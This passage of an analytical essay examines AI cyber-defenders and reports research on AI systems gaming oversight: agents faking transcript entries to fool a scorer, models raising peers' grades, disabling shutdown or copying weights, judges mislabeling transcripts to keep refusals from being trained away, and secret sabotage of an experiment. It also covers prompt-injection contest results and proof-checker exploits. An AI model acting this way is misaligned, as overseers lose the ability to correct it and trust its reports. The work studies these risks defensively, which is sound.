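Some numbers show how much this can weaken a test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model would misuse its authority in a real attack. A sound model passes the company's test 95 percent of the time. An unsound one passes 30 percent of the time if it doesn't realize it is being tested, and 95 percent of the time if it does. Let $q$ be the share of tests that the unsound model recognizes. After one pass, the chance that the model is unsound is

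$$\frac{0.2\,\bigl(0.95q + 0.3(1-q)\bigr)}{0.2\,\bigl(0.95q + 0.3(1-q)\bigr) + 0.8 \times 0.95}.$$

If the agent never recognizes a test, passing one lowers the company's doubt from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If it recognizes four tests in five, a pass lowers the doubt only to about 18 percent. If it recognizes every test, the doubt stays at 20 percent no matter how many it passes.

The value of $q$ for current models is hard to establish. Counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested could give too low a figure, because AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing, and they could presumably recognize a test without writing that down either. AISI also can't say when the agents in its July runs knew they were dealing with real people, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed.

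In the Hugging Face case, agents adjusted their conduct to the checks they expected. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they planned around the scorer they thought it described. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent faked some entries, all of them small trials as far as METR could tell. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found faked entries in the transcripts it received. They may be describing different logs. The agents focused on the automatic scorer and made little effort to hide their reasoning, which recorded the whole scheme.

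These agents knew they were being tested and misbehaved anyway, because they were trying to score well and believed they could fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring for testers, since awareness of a test evidently doesn't always produce good behavior. But bad behavior in a test can also be misleading, because an agent that believes it is attacking a fictional company may do things it would refuse to do to a real one.

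OpenAI's result with the Codex tools and instructions is similarly mixed. It is good news for customers who use the same setup. But if changing the text and tools around a model can cut its violations a hundredfold, a result from one setup is poor evidence about another. A company's defender would have its own tools and instructions, and it would face an attacker who can add text to what it reads.

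A tester could replay logs from an actual attack to make the test look real, but recorded logs don't change when the defender disconnects a server. A simulated network can respond, but the defender may recognize it as a simulation because it lacks ordinary activity such as payroll runs, complaints and forgotten passwords. The company could also test the defender on its live network, but mistakes there would harm real people, so it would have to limit what the defender can do.

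## Testing whether several defenders would fail together

The balance-of-power argument can hold even if some defenders fail tests like these. If one in ten has bad goals or breaks down under attack, the other nine may be enough. But the argument works only if the defenders mostly fail separately. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a flaw, which might come from the same training or the same base model. An attacker who finds that flaw could take out most of our defenders at once.

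### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose ten power companies each have a defender that fails in a serious attack with probability 0.1, and the country can cope as long as fewer than five fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly $k$ defenders fail is

$$\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{10-k}.$$

For $k = 5$ this is $252 \times 0.00001 \times 0.590$, or 0.149 percent. The terms for six to ten failures add another 0.015 percent, for a total of about 0.16 percent, or one serious attack in 600.

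Engineers who work on nuclear plants learned long ago not to rely on such figures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that a shared cause can defeat the purpose of having spare components, and they date the first guideline on modeling this to a reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failure probability $p$ into two parts. A fraction $\beta$ comes from a cause that all the components share, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component at a time. The model assumes that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs, as the software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model*. The chance that at least half the defenders fail is then

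$$\beta p + (1 - \beta p)\,Q,$$

where $Q$ is the chance that at least half fail from their own separate causes.

If 30 percent of each defender's failure probability comes from a shared cause, that cause has a probability of $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, and each defender has a 0.07 chance of failing by itself. Replacing 0.1 with 0.07 in the earlier sum gives a $Q$ of about 0.03 percent. Adding the probability of the shared cause brings the total to just over 3 percent, almost nineteen times the figure for independent failures.

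More defenders hardly help, because they reduce only $Q$:

| Defenders | Failures that make up at least half | Chance if independent | Chance if 30 percent is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16% | 3.03% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0007% | 3.00% |

Adding more defenders cannot bring the last column below $\beta p$, which is 3 percent. To get the figure for ten defenders down to 1 percent, their owners would have to reduce the shared part from 30 percent to about 9 percent, or make each defender more reliable.

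The 30 percent is only an illustration, since no one has measured $\beta$ well for AI defenders. The model is also crude, because many shared causes would affect only some of the defenders.

Shared causes of failure can sometimes lower the risk. Suppose ten laboratories store the design of the same pathogen, so that the attacker needs only one defender to fail. If the defenders fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. With the shared cause, more of the failures happen in the same attack, so the chance falls to 53 percent, which is still far too high.

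### How alike the models are

The value of $\beta$ depends largely on how similar the defenders are. Two good language models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

Data from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

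Models from the same developer agreed more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers know of no public connection between them. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get two whose mistakes are among the most similar.

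Some of this could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, the most accurate models will all give the right answer and the leaderboard will record a shared error. But the same pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. Still, the result suggests that consulting 20 language models can add little to consulting one. If one defender judges an intruder's activity harmless,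 most of the others might too.

None of these figures can be used as $\beta$, because $\beta$ depends on how often two models are wrong at once, and the figures only show which mistake they make when that happens. The models are also older than today's, and nobody was attacking them. Closer evidence comes from the Wireshark flaw described earlier, where many of the repair agents trusted the same false packet length.

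Using one AI to check another also works less well when the two are similar. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same answer. A defender that reviews a similar defender's decisions will tend to miss the errors they share.

Products from different vendors may even run on the same base model, the large general-purpose model underneath. There seems to be no public register where a buyer could check. The large repair programs described earlier come from just three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Suppose the ten power companies' defenders use three base models, four on one and three on each of the others, and a failure of a base model disables every defender built on it. At least five defenders then fail whenever two or more of the models do. Even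 if the three models fail independently, the chance of this is 2.8 percent, as in the table's first row, so the ten defenders provide only the safety of three.

### Whether the defenders would collude

Shared errors can disable the defenders without any of them intending it. The defenders might also collude against the people they are supposed to protect.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided", even if they are superintelligent. He returns to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. He thinks collusion becomes harder as the systems' tasks, information and incentives become more different, and people can choose all of these.

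For example, a company might ask one system to propose changes to its firewall and reward another for finding faults in the proposals. The company sometimes plants a bad proposal as a test, and it never tells either system which others are involved. A system trying to slip in a harmful change would need help from a partner it can't identify. The partner would have to give up a guaranteed reward for a share in some later gain, without knowing whether the proposal is a test.

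Larger groups should find it harder to keep a plot secret. If each system is 90 percent likely to keep quiet about a plot, a plotter with one partner has a 90 percent chance of avoiding exposure. With nine partners who decide independently, the chance falls to $0.9^{9}$, or 39 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, doubts that the AIs would decide independently. In a public exchange with Drexler, he argued that it is hubris to expect twenty entities much smarter than us to betray each other when all of them would do better by cooperating. They could predict one another's reasoning, and each could cooperate on condition that the others did. People couldn't join the bargain because they can't predict the machines' reasoning well enough to know which promises the machines would keep. He expects the 90 percent in the calculation to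 rise to nearly 100, at which point the number of partners makes no difference.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem, not a general claim about what smart entities do. He also objected to picturing every capable system as a mind with its own aims, since a system can be extremely good at a limited task without having aims.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate with each other, but he asks what they could do to protect us from the stronger systems that follow within months. Drexler would have the weaker systems design and test defenses beforehand, while people still have far more resources than any future attacker. So they disagree partly about whether the sweet spot Carlsmith hopes for exists.

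Pre-delegated defense is a harder case for Drexler's argument than the one he wrote about. A system that answers a question and stops has few chances to find partners, but a network defender runs continuously alongside other defenders and, in designs like the NATO group's, exchanges messages with them. If the defenders are copies of one model, they can also predict each other without extraordinary intelligence, because each can use its own likely behavior as a guide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, nearly all of which ran on one model, set up a message board that nobody had given them.

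### Experiments on models that protect other models

A weaker form of cooperation is easier to test. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, reports that models act to protect other models from shutdown. The experiments took place in a fictional AI company, as Kahn (2026) explains in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown. It only learned from company documents how well the two had worked together before.

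All eight models tested protected a peer model in some runs by raising its failing grades, changing the settings that controlled its shutdown, or copying its weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials when it and the peer had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and calling the shutdown unethical. The models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often.

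Song worries about companies that use one AI to monitor another. If the monitor protects its peer by not reporting failures, she says, "the entire oversight architecture breaks", according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). Axios reports that some critics argue that the models may have recognized a simulation, and that the results may be due more to the experiment's setup than to any cooperation between AIs. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks it more likely that the models "are just doing weird things". Potter replied that her team had named an outcome and never claimed that the models had a motive.

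Prompts can also create such behavior. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier evidence of models resisting shutdown to prompts that stressed how important the assigned goal was. The behavior almost disappeared without that wording. Song says her team's prompts contained no such wording.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the models. The pattern held in most scenarios, but some rates were quite different. Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter's team reran that model in the team's original setup, the results had also changed. Google may have altered the model in the meantime.

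The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence that the models weren't siding with machines against people, so the results give less support to Yudkowsky. But a company that used such a model as a monitor would still get overly favorable reports.

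The presence of another model can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found that GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1 percent of trials when given no information about a peer and in 43 percent when given that information. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2 and 83 percent. A company that tests its defenders one at a time could miss this effect. Yang's four models also behaved quite differently. Some overrode the instructions, some refused openly and some complied fully.

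A different experiment gives a better reason to avoid a monitor from the defender's own developer. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The prompt also said that developers would use transcripts marked as not following instructions to train future models not to behave that way.

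Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 percent of 90 calls each. In their reasoning, they often justified this as protecting the refusals from being trained away. Judges from four other developers were wrong in 1 to 14 percent of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate dropped from 74 to 3 percent. A stricter definition of compliance also greatly reduced the errors, and many of the Claude judges then declined to give a label. But some still gave the wrong label even with an official option to decline.

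Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers by these results, because they chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider right. A similar test built around another developer's values might reverse the order. Every refusal also came from a Claude model, so the experiment can't separate loyalty to Claude from agreement with what it did. Either motive would create much the same problem for defense. If a hospital orders its defender to disconnect the records system and the defender refuses because it thinks patients will suffer, a monitor from the same developer may share that opinion and report that the defender complied.

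Using different models would help more with another failure in the same study. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. The researchers developed the scenario partly on Gemini, which may have exaggerated the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all models share every bad tendency.

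### One text that turns several defenders

Hijacking can make defenders fail together even if they are perfectly aligned and would never collude. The attacker writes some of the logs, mail and code that a defender has to read, so if he finds a text that hijacks one defender, he can use it against every copy of that defender. Copies may respond differently because a language model's output is partly random, but their responses are similar enough for $\beta$ to be close to 1.

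Two large public contests have measured how often such attacks succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one that included both direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers one with only indirect attacks. In most of that second contest's scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user.

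| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Counted per attempt, the 2025 and 2026 contests look much alike, although the headline success rates fell sharply. The 2025 rate for indirect attacks was 27.1 percent, while the 2026 rates ranged from 0.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The 2026 rates are shares of all attempts, but the 27.1 percent can't be. The 2025 contest's overall rate, calculated the same way as the 27.1 percent, is 12.7 percent, yet 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4 percent. Even the per-attempt comparison is rough, because most of the 2026 scenarios also required the attack to stay hidden.

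In some respects the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the agent's conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, and developers have since released newer models, which may be harder to fool.

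A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. Successes in the 2026 contest rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63 percent. The company might notice 200 attempts on its own network, but it wouldn't see them if the attacker practiced on his own copy of the defender, as the Go adversaries did.

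Using different models gives some protection. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen models but on none of the closed models. They also found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Participants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another, which may have exaggerated how easily attacks transfer. Attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on models that were not part of it, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

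The binomial formula suits failures that happen by chance, but an attacker who has no text that works on every model can prepare a separate one for each. Suppose ten defenders use ten different models, each as robust as the best in the 2026 contest, and the attacker can try 200 texts on each in private. He then has about an 88 percent chance of finding a working text for at least five of them. He may have to do up to ten times the work because the models differ, which is useful, but he doesn't need extraordinary luck to succeed.

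A hijacked defender can also pass the injected text to other defenders. Dziemian and colleagues cite research on injected instructions that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. The NATO group wanted its agents to share information, which makes sense against malware but gives injected text a way to reach every agent. If the first hijacked defender's report looks normal, as most scenarios in the 2026 contest required, people may not learn that anything is wrong until several defenders have failed.

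### What real diversity would take

To keep its defenders from failing together, a company should make them differ wherever they could share a flaw. They should run on base models from different developers, though these models will probably still share many errors. They should read different sources, so that one planted text doesn't reach all of them. The software around the models should differ, because full disks probably stopped some of the contest systems regardless of which model they used. A defender that checks another's work shouldn't see the other's conclusions before reaching its own.

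To find out whether this worked, the company has to run the defenders through the same exercises and count how often they fail together. If it sees no joint failure in 100 exercises, it can be 95 percent confident that the chance of one is below about 3 percent. Showing that the chance is as low as 0.16 percent, the figure for ten independent defenders, would take about 1,800 exercises without a joint failure. The company would also have to repeat much of this testing after a developer updates a model, and the results would apply only to the kinds of attack it had tried.

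Using different defenders may also mean accepting some worse ones. In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. If each defender can act alone, adding a weaker one gives the attacker an easier way to get harmful authority.

The company can avoid this by requiring two defenders to agree before either disconnects anything. Suppose each wrongly proposes a disconnection in 10 percent of cases and misses 10 percent of real attacks. If they err independently, both wrongly propose a disconnection in 1 percent of cases, and at least one misses the attack in 19 percent of real attacks. If 30 percent of their errors have a shared cause, wrongful disconnections rise to about 3.5 percent and missed attacks fall to about 16 percent. In both cases, requiring agreement causes fewer harmful disconnections than relying on one defender, but lets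 more intruders stay.

The most different defender a company can add is probably one that isn't a language model. One example is a fixed rule that cuts off a server after a certain amount of data leaves it. A message in a log can't override the rule, and its mistakes don't come from the model's training. But the rule will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker who knows the limit can stay under it. An analyst on shift differs from both the model and the rule, but needs a salary and takes 25 minutes per alert.

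## Replacing trust in the agent with checks on what it does

A fixed rule or an analyst can also check a capable defender instead of replacing it. This is the strongest reply to the charge that the balance-of-power argument is circular. If people can check what a defender produces before it takes effect, or if it has too little power to do serious harm, they don't need to know its goals. Checking is often much easier than doing the work. For example, testing a safe's combination takes seconds, even though finding it may take all day.

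### Trust and reliance

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, distinguish trusting a system from relying on it. People who trust a system give it a task with little or no control over how the system does it, while people who rely on it keep some control, above all the ability to stop it. Taddeo and her co-authors think trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted, because a system's good record doesn't show how it will respond to a new attack or whether someone has planted a back door in it. They still favor delegating cybersecurity tasks to AI, as long as people supervise it.

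They recommend that suppliers develop these systems in house and train them against simulated attackers. They also recommend constant monitoring with a clone, a second copy of the defender that runs in a controlled environment and regularly faces simulated attacks. The clone's behavior is the baseline, and the monitor raises an alert when the live copy departs from it by more than a set amount.

A clone could reveal that an attacker has tampered with the live copy. It helps much less with a flaw that both copies share, such as an objective that generalized badly, because the copies will agree. A defender facing a new kind of attack should do things the clone never did, so the alert may come just when the company most needs the defender to adapt. If a person has to investigate the alert, the approval time $h$ returns, but now comes after the action. Until someone can step in, the company is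 trusting the defender in Taddeo and colleagues' sense.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defense against misuse should not depend on model alignment. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketing department or a fraudster will send it, and the email's harmfulness depends on such facts. The GTG-1002 operators exploited this by splitting their attack into harmless-looking tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses closer to the victim, for example in email filters, where they work no matter which model the attacker used. For AI systems that act on their own, they recommend established engineering methods such as audits, restricted access rights and automatic cut-offs.

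The argument is convincing about the attacker's model, which defenders can't align anyway, but it is harder to apply to the defender's own model. An email filter does one limited job, but an adaptive defender is useful because it can take actions nobody planned. Controls designed for planned actions may not fit those.

### Proving what a program can do

Formal verification offers the firmest control, and its best-known product is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs apart and determines what each may access. Let $B$ be the set of everything the program can do on any input, and $A$ the set of everything its specification allows. The proof establishes that

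$$B \subseteq A.$$

A test checks that the results are in $A$ for some inputs, whereas the proof covers all inputs, including ones that attackers haven't thought of yet. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof mechanically and rejects any invalid one. Nobody has to trust the author of the proof, so in principle a misaligned AI could write it.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and nine more improving the tools they used.

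DARPA tested formal methods on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS). It first gave a team of professional hackers six weeks with a small quadcopter, its source code and its documents. They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Researchers then used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The hackers had another six weeks with full access to the new code and couldn't break in by radio.

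The next trial is closer to the problem of an untrusted defender. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the critical software, and the other ran ordinary Linux and a camera program. DARPA gave the hackers administrator rights in the Linux partition, so they could run anything there. The hackers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't get out of the partition or affect the flight. They also failed on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter with the same protection. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that the hackers later tried again with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

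The helicopter was safe even though the software in the second partition was hostile. A company could put an adaptive defender in the camera program's place, with a small verified program between it and the network. In its last phase, HACMS produced something similar, a verified "geofence" that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor a camera infected before delivery could make the helicopter leave that area. For a network defender, the verified program might be one that blocks any command to disconnect both copies of a hospital's records server.

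Such a gate adds almost no delay, because people do the slow work beforehand. Some logical questions can even be answered during the attack by SMT solvers, programs that automatically answer questions written in a simple logical language. These solvers run a billion times a day in the security controls for Amazon's S3 storage service, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. A similar program could check whether any firewall change a defender proposes would let outsiders reach the database.

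### A proof is only as good as its specification

If the specification allows too much, $A$ is too large, but $B \subseteq A$ still holds. Suppose a hospital proves that its gate never lets a defender cut off a machine on the list of patient-care systems. A nurse's computer that displays heart-monitor readings isn't on the list, because someone set it up last month without telling IT. The gate lets the defender cut it off, which is consistent with the proof because the proof covers only listed machines.

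A specification also has to require the system to do its job. The HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter ignores any message without valid credentials. A quadcopter that ignored every message would also meet that requirement, so they proved that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. A network defender could satisfy the rule "no intruder's program may run on our servers" by switching off all the servers. To rule this out, the hospital has to specify which services must keep running, for whom, and how much risk of an intrusion it will accept to keep them running. The designers of the CAGE rewards had to make the same trade-off.

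The proof also assumes that the hardware and some of the code work correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the system. Some devices can write directly to memory, so a program that controls one might overwrite the kernel unless engineers also verify the software that drives the device. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program might still pass on a secret through how long its operations take. DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition therefore holds only under assumptions like these. The trials also did not include attacks on the hardware.

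More recently, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them, and proved much of it correct. In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent test the library with 105 million fuzzing runs, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. It also found that the library could be crashed by a 156-byte file with a stated data size of several exabytes.

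The crash came from the code that reads archive files, and the agents had proved nothing about that code. One of the main theorems was that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but this doesn't cover a file that an attacker wrote by hand. DARPA blames faulty parsers, the code that reads outside input, for a significant share of successful attacks, so the unproved part was an obvious target.

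### When an AI writes the proof

AI could do much of the work of writing proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run locally that proved 341 of 660 important theorems (52 percent) from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27 percent, on a different selection of 340 theorems. But the model started from theorems and supporting results that people had already worked out, and a kernel with half its theorems proved could still have a flaw that violates one of the others.

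The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification common. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a model's invented proof steps do no harm because the checker rejects them, and that the difficulty moves to stating what people want proved. AI can help with that too. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in a benchmark, which is impressive for small, well-described problems. But if one agent writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make its work easier by choosing a weak specification, and the checker will still accept the proof, so a person who knows the hospital has to read the specification.

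Kleppmann also thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. Two bugs found in July 2026 make this look optimistic. Lean (2026) fixed one on 22 July that let a malicious program make the core of the checker accept any theorem, including a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Lean fixed a second bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that also worked against the tool meant for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Another, independently written checker didn't share that bug, but Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit a different bug in each.

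Kumar used his bug to write a fake proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, but anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager in which one side predicts that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. For now, an honest mistake has little chance of fooling the checker, but a capable agent that is trying to fool it has a better chance. The agent's owner should therefore run the proof through several checkers on a computer the agent can't reach.

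### Extending proofs to an AI's actions

A gate can check one command against a list. In Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the ambition is to guarantee that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. This takes three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
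- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a hospital, the world model would include which wards depend on which servers. The specification might require that the chance of any ward losing its heart monitors for more than 30 seconds stay below one in 100,000. The verifier would approve a disconnection only if it could show that the chance was below this limit.

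Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give such assurance. A proof, unlike a test, holds whether or not the system detects that it is being tested. They compare AI with the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade, before engineers understood the theory better. Network defense differs from bridge-building because intruders look for weak points. A world model for it has to cover whatever an intruder might do next, as well as what the staff will do when a screen goes blank.

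The proposal requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Many companies don't have an accurate list of their own machines, so such a guarantee for a whole network is a long way off. It is more realistic for a small, stable part, such as the controls of a pump. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification that closely matches what people intend. Any mismatch is the alignment problem again, but people can read the specification and argue about it months before an attack.

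### A predictor that vets the defender

If nobody can list every harmful effect, a system with broad knowledge, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, could judge each action as it comes up. Scientist AI would estimate what is true without pursuing goals. When the defender proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it will cause harm, and a simple program would block the action if that probability is too high.

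The predictor must not acquire goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) suggests two precautions. One is a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers. Otherwise the predictor might learn to make its predictions come true. If it predicts that a server will be offline tonight and the staff shut the server down in response, the prediction was correct, and training would reinforce it. The other precaution is to ask only about hypothetical situations, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

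The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the closest existing systems are ordinary language models that review other models' work, with mixed results. METR's reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they reviewed, and Claude judges mislabeled transcripts to protect refusals. A true Scientist AI would have no preferences to protect, but it could still share a defender's factual errors if developers trained both on the same data. The reply to the circularity charge is therefore weaker here than for proofs. A proof checker is a fairly small program that people can inspect, but the predictor is another large trained system whose honesty needs its own evidence.

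Speed isn't much of an obstacle, since a model can check an action in seconds, while the analyst takes 25 minutes. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a defender proposes 1,000 actions a month, ten of them harmful, and the predictor blocks 95 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the others. On average it stops 9.5 harmful actions and 49.5 good ones. Having an analyst review every blocked action would take about 25 hours a month, which is manageable. But the good actions it blocks will probably be the unusual ones, which may be needed against an unusual attack.

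The rule for blocking must also account for the harm from doing nothing. A 1 percent limit would stop a defender from disconnecting the hospital's records even if there was a 50 percent chance that an intruder was about to encrypt them. A better rule would compare the expected harm of acting with the expected harm of waiting, but the predictor can't determine from facts alone how bad a day without records is compared with a theft.

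### Dividing the work among narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler suggests that people can get very broad capability by combining many services that each do a limited task and then stop, without building a single agent with long-term goals. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system from the AI Cyber Challenge, worked somewhat like this, with a separate agent for each step of a repair. Repairs in that contest took about 45 minutes, and people could inspect the result of each step.

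During an attack, a company could have one service read the logs and fill in a form with the account, the machine, the time and the amount of data. A second service would receive only the form and choose a response from a list, and an ordinary program would carry it out. The whole process would take seconds. If an intruder plants a fake notice in a log to get the alarm sensor switched off, the form has no field for that request. The notice could still trick the first service into reporting the wrong machine, but its instructions couldn't reach the second.

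The company still has to trust the code that connects the services, and to check that the services don't together cause harm that none would cause alone. Information also gets lost whenever one service passes work to another. A new kind of attack may show up as an odd detail that doesn't fit the form, and a single agent reading everything would have a better chance of noticing it. Companies will be tempted to add more fields, then a field for free text, and eventually to merge the services. Each change might catch more intruders, but together they would recreate the single agent that the design was meant to avoid.

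### Limiting what the defender may do

The owner can also limit the defender's authority, for instance to steps that people can undo, such as isolating a server for ten minutes or suspending an account until morning. The machines in the 2016 contest also worked under strict limits. An ordinary permission system can enforce the limits immediately, and people then need to trust only that system and whoever decided which steps count as reversible. That decision is hard because some containment does harm before anyone reverses it. A hospital can reconnect its records system in a minute, but that doesn't help a patient who got the wrong drug while it was off. Some of the applications that the European Commission shut down in October 2026 were still down four weeks later. In an extreme case, Vermeer considers shutting down the global internet to contain a rogue AI. People could presumably restore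 the connections later, but the shutdown would severely disrupt essential services, and responders would have to coordinate the hunt for the AI without the internet.

### What the checks cost

Vermeer worries that a defender under control can't compete with an attacker that isn't. Verified software is only slightly slower than unverified software. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 needs 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, and a comparable unverified kernel needs 206. If a defender's effectiveness fell by the same proportion, $k$ in the earlier formula would be about 0.91, and 10 to 20 percent more computing power would make up for it. Verification is a greater burden during development, because it takes years of expert work and leads developers to leave out features that would be hard to verify.

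More computing power can't make up for actions that a check forbids. A defender confined to its owner's network can't remove an intruder's program from the dental clinic's server, even if that would end the attack. Most of us would want this restriction, and the company can cut its connection to the clinic instead. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI can't be confined to one network, because its whole task is to enter other people's machines around the world. Nobody could list in advance what it may do on each machine, and those machines would have no verified kernel to confine it. His dilemma is therefore serious for the defender he imagines but fairly mild for one that protects a known network.

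The alignment problem comes back on the known network when the checks don't allow the best response. The owner can then accept the loss, call in a person or loosen the check. Attackers who know the checks will try to create such situations, so the owner should expect them more often than they come up in exercises.

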